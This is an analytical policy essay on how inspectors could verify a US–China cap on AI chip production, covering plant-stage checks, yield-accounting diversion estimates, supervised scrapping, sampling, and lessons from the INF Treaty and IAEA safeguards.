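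Critics of Plan A doubt that China would be pessimistic enough to want a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, describes China as a rising and confident power that leads in many industries, including batteries, industrial robots and older kinds of chips. The critique puts the American lead in AI at about eight months. It is uncertain whether that lead will grow or shrink, or whether Chinese leaders would see it as a serious threat. In reply, one of the plan's authors agreed that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but argued that the US would then have more reason to want one.

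According to the critique, neither country is also likely to put its economy at its rival's mercy without clear rules for settling disputes. Plan A mostly leaves disputes to bargaining between governments. A production cap would cause many disputes, for example over which chips count and when an old chip needs replacing. The MIRI draft has formal procedures, but its council has only two members and decides by consensus, so if they disagreed, the existing rule would stay in force.

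China's drive for self-sufficiency makes the choice of what to cap especially important. At 10 H100-equivalents per wafer, replacing 400,000 H100-equivalents a year would take about 3,300 logic wafers a month, a small fraction of the reported national target of 100,000. China could accept that limit on AI chips and still build most of its planned capacity for phones and other products. It would keep a large breakout reserve, because it could switch those lines to AI chips. A limit on all 7nm-class capacity would shrink the reserve but also restrict an industry that China wants for many reasons besides AI.

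China would also want to make its replacement chips at home, because importing them would make it dependent on foreign suppliers again. Inspectors might prefer imports, because they are easier to count and domestic chipmakers would lose practice.

The US would give up more chips than China. At the same retirement rate, its replacement level would be 4 million H100-equivalents a year, while Nvidia alone will make about 23 million in 2026 for customers worldwide. Nvidia would have strong reasons to oppose the cap, and Forethought notes that it has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips. In return, China's reserve would be smaller and the US would have more warning of a breakout. These benefits would matter much more to a government that wanted to keep everyone below a dangerous level of AI than to one that mainly wanted to stay ahead.

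The two countries would also argue about how large a stock each should have. A replacement cap would lock in China's disadvantage, much as the naval treaty locked in Japan's. According to Forethought, Plan A is more generous because China's share of the world's compute would rise from 8% before the deal to 20% in 2040, while the American share would fall from 80% to 35%. Forethought worries that this would put China in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed. China might instead accept a smaller share of chips in exchange for an end to export controls on chipmaking equipment. But the machines it then bought would add to the breakout reserve that the production cap was supposed to limit.

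## What inspectors could verify at a chip plant

The replacement cap described above would let China make 400,000 H100-equivalents a year, which takes about 40,000 logic wafers. Inspectors would have to confirm that China's plants made no more than that. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest inspecting plants to check the number and type of chips they make, if necessary by sampling chips partway through production or monitoring the plant continuously. Inspectors would learn more at some stages of production than at others.

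| Stage | What inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | Blank wafers bought, wafers entering the line, exposures on each scanner | Phone and AI wafers look alike at the start |
| Masks in use | Which mask sets the plant owns and loads | The plant could hide a duplicate set |
| Dies tested | Working and failed dies on each wafer | The plant runs the test |
| Memory stacks made | HBM wafers started, stacks bonded, stacks that work | Half of Huawei's 2026 chips need no HBM |
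| Packages assembled | Dies and memory going in, working and failed chips coming out | Dies kept in storage never get this far |
| Chips shipped | Serial numbers, compared with the plant's records | Misses any chip the plant never recorded |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests putting instruments on chipmaking machines or their power supply to catch a plant that under-reports its output. For example, a counter on each lithography scanner could record exposures. At 40 immersion exposures per wafer, the middle assumption used earlier, 40,000 wafers take 1.6 million exposures. But plants redo some exposures to correct mistakes. If inspectors misjudged the number of repeats by 5% of all exposures, they could miss 2,000 wafers, enough for 50,000 Ascend 950 packages.

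Inspectors would learn more from the masks, which determine whether a line makes phone processors or AI dies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes checking earlier, by working with the companies that sell chip design software. That would do little about the Ascend 950, since Huawei has already designed it and SMIC has the masks.

A simpler check is the size of the dies. A wafer holds about 460 Kirin 9020 phone dies or 143 Ascend 950 dies, so a camera could tell the two kinds apart by their spacing on the wafer without recording any circuits. Huawei could get around this by building AI chips from phone-sized dies, but each chip would then need more complex packaging.

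For chips that have left the plant, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how inspectors could compare the chips at a site with the serial numbers on record. It also recommends checking the identity of company representatives, because in one smuggling case a defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Serial numbers help inspectors find chips that went missing after production only if the plant recorded those chips.

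### Why packaging gives the best count

Logic plants are hard to monitor because they make AI chips alongside other products. In Patel and colleagues' main scenario, Ascend chips need at most 20,000 of the 45,000 advanced wafers SMIC could process each month at the end of 2025. Inspectors would also have to check the other 25,000 to confirm that they were used for other products.

Ordinary phone processors don't need the packaging that joins large dies side by side. SJ Semiconductor had about 85% of China's market for this packaging in 2024, according to TrendForce, so inspectors at its plants could have seen most of China's AI chips that year. Competitors have been expanding since. Demand from AI chip designers raised multi-chip packaging from 5.3% of SJ Semiconductor's revenue in 2022 to more than 56% by mid-2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters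 in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026).

Packaging also leaves less scrap to check than wafer fabrication does. At the yields used earlier, 40,000 wafers would supply about 1 million Ascend 950 packages, of which 200,000 would fail. The same wafers would contain more than 3.7 million failed dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is easy to watch for similar reasons. Stacking it requires special equipment, and little besides AI chips uses it. Each 950DT needs four stacks, so the number of stacks limits how many 950DTs Huawei can make. But inspectors who watched only HBM would miss every 950PR, which Epoch AI expects to account for 43% of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026.

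Packaging plants are the best place to count China's finished AI chips, but inspectors there could miss a breakout reserve, because a government could store the dies and package them later. Packaging lines are also easier to build or hide than logic plants. Inspectors would still need to count logic dies, and yield, the share of dies that work, would complicate that count.

### The yield accounting problem

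Most large dies from a Chinese plant don't work, and the plant throws them away. If inspectors don't know the true yield, they can't tell from the number of finished chips whether the missing dies were scrap or the plant kept some good ones. The possible diversion is:

unexplained dies = wafers × dies per wafer × error in the yield

Suppose 35% of a plant's Ascend 950 dies work but it reports 33%. Across 40,000 wafers with 143 dies each, the two-point difference is about 114,000 unreported good dies. These would be enough for 57,000 packages, or 29,000 H100-equivalents, if the plant could also obtain enough memory.

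| Yield understated by | Unexplained dies | Packages | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 29,000 | 14,000 | 7,000 |
| 2 points | 114,000 | 57,000 | 29,000 |
| 5 points | 286,000 | 143,000 | 72,000 |
| 10 points | 572,000 | 286,000 | 143,000 |

These figures ignore packaging losses. If 80% of packages survived, the two-point error would amount to 23,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is only 6% of what the cap allows, so it would hardly matter in a race. But it is more than twice the roughly 10,000 that could exceed a 10^24 FLOP limit within three days.

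A two-percentage-point error in reported yield would be hard to spot. Outside reports of Ascend yields have ranged from 20% to 40%, and real yields change as engineers adjust the process. The plant could report a real improvement six months late and keep the extra dies, without having to invent a problem.

Getting enough memory would be easy if the plant made 950PRs. The 57,000 packages would need about as much memory as 610,000 phones, or 1.3% of the phones Huawei sold in China in 2025.

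Chip designers face a commercial version of this problem. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) lists "overbuilding", in which a manufacturer makes more chips than the customer ordered, among the risks of outsourcing. It covers a partial remedy, which is to divide the work between a trusted and an untrusted plant. A treaty could copy this by having an inspected plant add the last layers of wiring, without which the dies are useless. But these layers are relatively coarse, so China could probably add them elsewhere with older machines.

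### Supervised scrapping and independent testing

The most direct remedy is to make plants keep their failed dies. In the example, the plant prints 5.72 million dies and declares 1.89 million good ones, so inspectors should find 3.83 million in the scrap. If the plant has secretly removed 114,000 dies, the scrap will be short by that number.

A plant that cheated carefully would replace the missing dies with bad ones from undeclared wafers, so that the count still matched. Alternatively, it could label good dies as failures, leave them in the scrap and collect them after the inspectors had gone. Inspectors would therefore need to retest some of the scrap and watch its destruction. For retired chips, Baker proposes either destroying them with inspectors present and cameras running or storing them until they are obsolete. Either method could work for failed dies.

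Retesting needs surprisingly few dies. If 114,000 good dies are mixed into 3.83 million, they make up 3% of the scrap. The number inspectors must test to have a chance P of finding at least one is:

sample size = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − share of good dies)

If a plant deliberately labeled working dies as rejects, and these made up 3% of its reject pile, inspectors would need to retest 99 randomly chosen rejects for a 95% chance of finding at least one. One good die would not prove cheating, because ordinary tests sometimes reject dies that work. If 1% of honest rejects passed a second test, a sample of 500 would contain about five good dies at an honest plant and 20 at the cheating one, a difference that would be hard to explain as test error.

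Inspectors could also measure the yield by testing randomly chosen whole wafers. If yields varied from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, inspectors would need about 1,500 wafers, or 4% of the year's output, to estimate the average to within half a point. An error of half a point could still leave 14,000 packages undetected, so sampling is a useful check on supervised scrapping but a poor substitute for it.

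Both checks depend on who controls the testing equipment. A plant could falsify its yield with a few test engineers, far fewer people than it would need to run a hidden plant. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes automated, independent testing of every unit for a different product, the security processors that would enforce rules on AI chips. It also proposes on-site staff and tamper-evident packaging for components shipped between plants. The testing volume would be manageable for AI dies too. Testing 5.72 million a year means about 650 an hour, which 11 machines running nonstop could handle if each test took a minute.

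### How ready the methods are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inspection and continuous monitoring of chip plants as highly feasible and estimates that governments could set them up in less than a year. Barnett and colleagues are less confident, though the two papers share an author.

| Measure | *Mechanisms to Verify* | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
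| Inspecting and monitoring plants | High, under 1 year | Medium |
| Tracking or controlling materials and equipment | Medium, 1–3 years | Medium |
| Giving each chip a secure identity | High, 1–3 years | – |
| Confirming that a plant has shut down | – | High |
| Checking that new chips contain the required controls | – | Low |

The ratings use different scales. In *Mechanisms to Verify*, "High" means the authors know of no major technological hurdle. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. For Barnett and colleagues, "Medium" means implementing a method would take significant effort. Both ratings could be right, since inspectors already know how to count wafers and install cameras, but nobody has used those methods to check a chipmaker's yield when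 its government was hostile. "Medium" seems more accurate for enforcing a numerical cap.

Plant inspections have also received less attention than inspections of data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and sorted their measures into 15 kinds for controlling monitored sites, 11 for tracking new chips and eight for finding hidden capacity. Seven of the proposals would put inspectors at sites that use chips, but only three include inspections of chip plants. By their count, the two proposals with production caps don't include plant inspections. Both would still track chips from production, however, and Scher and colleagues would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and finding hidden stocks need more work. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's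 enforcement, which is the central difficulty at a plant like SMIC's.

### Factory gates and nuclear accounts

The INF Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for monitoring a sensitive factory from outside. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and let each side keep inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors checked any vehicle leaving the plant that was big enough to carry a missile. They could do this without seeing how the plant built its missiles.

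Baker suggests similar monitoring at chip plants. It would protect SMIC's secrets, but chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles. The 114,000 dies in the example would weigh about 80 kilograms, so a year's diversion would fit in a car. Gate monitoring would work better for incoming goods, since a lithography scanner is too large to sneak past an inspector.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, but Russia later developed a banned one. The United States accused Russia of the violation about five years after development began. The treaty's own inspections had ended in 2001, before that program started. American inspectors stayed at the Votkinsk missile plant until 2009 under a separate treaty, START I, but they could check only what left that plant. The violation is therefore weak evidence against gate monitoring and better evidence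 that inspections should last as long as the limits they enforce.

Nuclear accounting is closer to what a chip plant would need. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks declared stocks of nuclear material with a simple balance:

unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Measurement errors can hide a diversion at a chip plant, as they can at a nuclear plant. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb. Dies are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them and trace each one to its place on a wafer.

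The method has worked well at declared sites. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. The serious failures involved facilities that governments had not declared. Good accounting at SMIC might likewise push a cheating government toward hidden plants or stocks it already had.

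Those older stocks may be a bigger problem than yield. The balance is only as accurate as its opening figure, and estimates of Huawei's spare dies at the end of 2026 range from almost none to nearly 2 million. The high estimate would be enough for 600,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei had the memory, and it equals about 26 years of the two-point diversion after packaging losses. TSMC's records could show how many dies it sold, but inspectors would need SMIC's and Huawei's old production records to work out how many remain.

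Chip plants would also need more frequent checks than nuclear facilities. Most of the roughly 700 facilities the IAEA covers undergo a full physical inventory once a year, which at a large facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks. Packaging an Ascend takes about two months, so a plant could turn diverted dies into chips long before a yearly check. Monthly checks would be safer, but inspectors would have to do them while the plant kept running. The example plant would contain roughly 10,000 unfinished wafers at any time if each took three months to process, or 20,000 if each took six. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections as a share of the world economy, or less than ten times as much, but this assumes that inspectors can verify a plant's output without interrupting production.

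### What China would object to

The most obvious objection to inspections is that they could expose trade secrets. SMIC's patterning steps and machine settings took years to develop, and the US government could judge from its yields how well export controls are working. Yet inspectors need the yield to balance the accounts. One solution is for both governments to examine a computer that would take in the plant's data and report only whether the numbers add up. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose mutually vetted devices of this kind for data centers, but warn that many of the technologies they describe don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

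Until such devices are ready, inspectors could use cruder checks, such as measuring die sizes, counting wafers and supervising scrapping. They could also interview staff and encourage whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider these methods fairly simple to set up, though their success would depend on how many people knew about the deception and how loyal they were. A Chinese engineer might reasonably doubt that any treaty could protect someone who reported the government.

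The harder objection may be that inspections would expose China to more sanctions. Inspectors at SMIC's plants would see which foreign machines it has, and perhaps which companies supplied the parts. Some of those machines reportedly came through intermediaries that misled the American suppliers. The US could use this information to restrict more companies. An agreement could require inspectors from third countries, forbid governments from using inspection data for export controls, and grant an amnesty for machines that China declared at the start. China would still have to trust that none of the data reached the US Commerce Department.

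China wouldn't want foreigners examining chips for its weapons, but exempting military production lines would leave a large gap in inspections. By the estimate used earlier, a line making just 2,000 wafers a month could produce up to 20,000 H100-equivalents in that time. A narrower exemption could let China hide the circuits and the customer's name while inspectors measured the dies and counted the wafers. That should be enough to confirm that a line was not making Ascend-sized dies.

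The US and its partners would want similar protections, because a reciprocal agreement would send Chinese inspectors into TSMC, Intel and Micron plants. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information from both sides. Because the two governments share this risk, they can more easily negotiate narrow inspections, but each secret they agreed to protect would also give a cheating manufacturer a way to hide dies.
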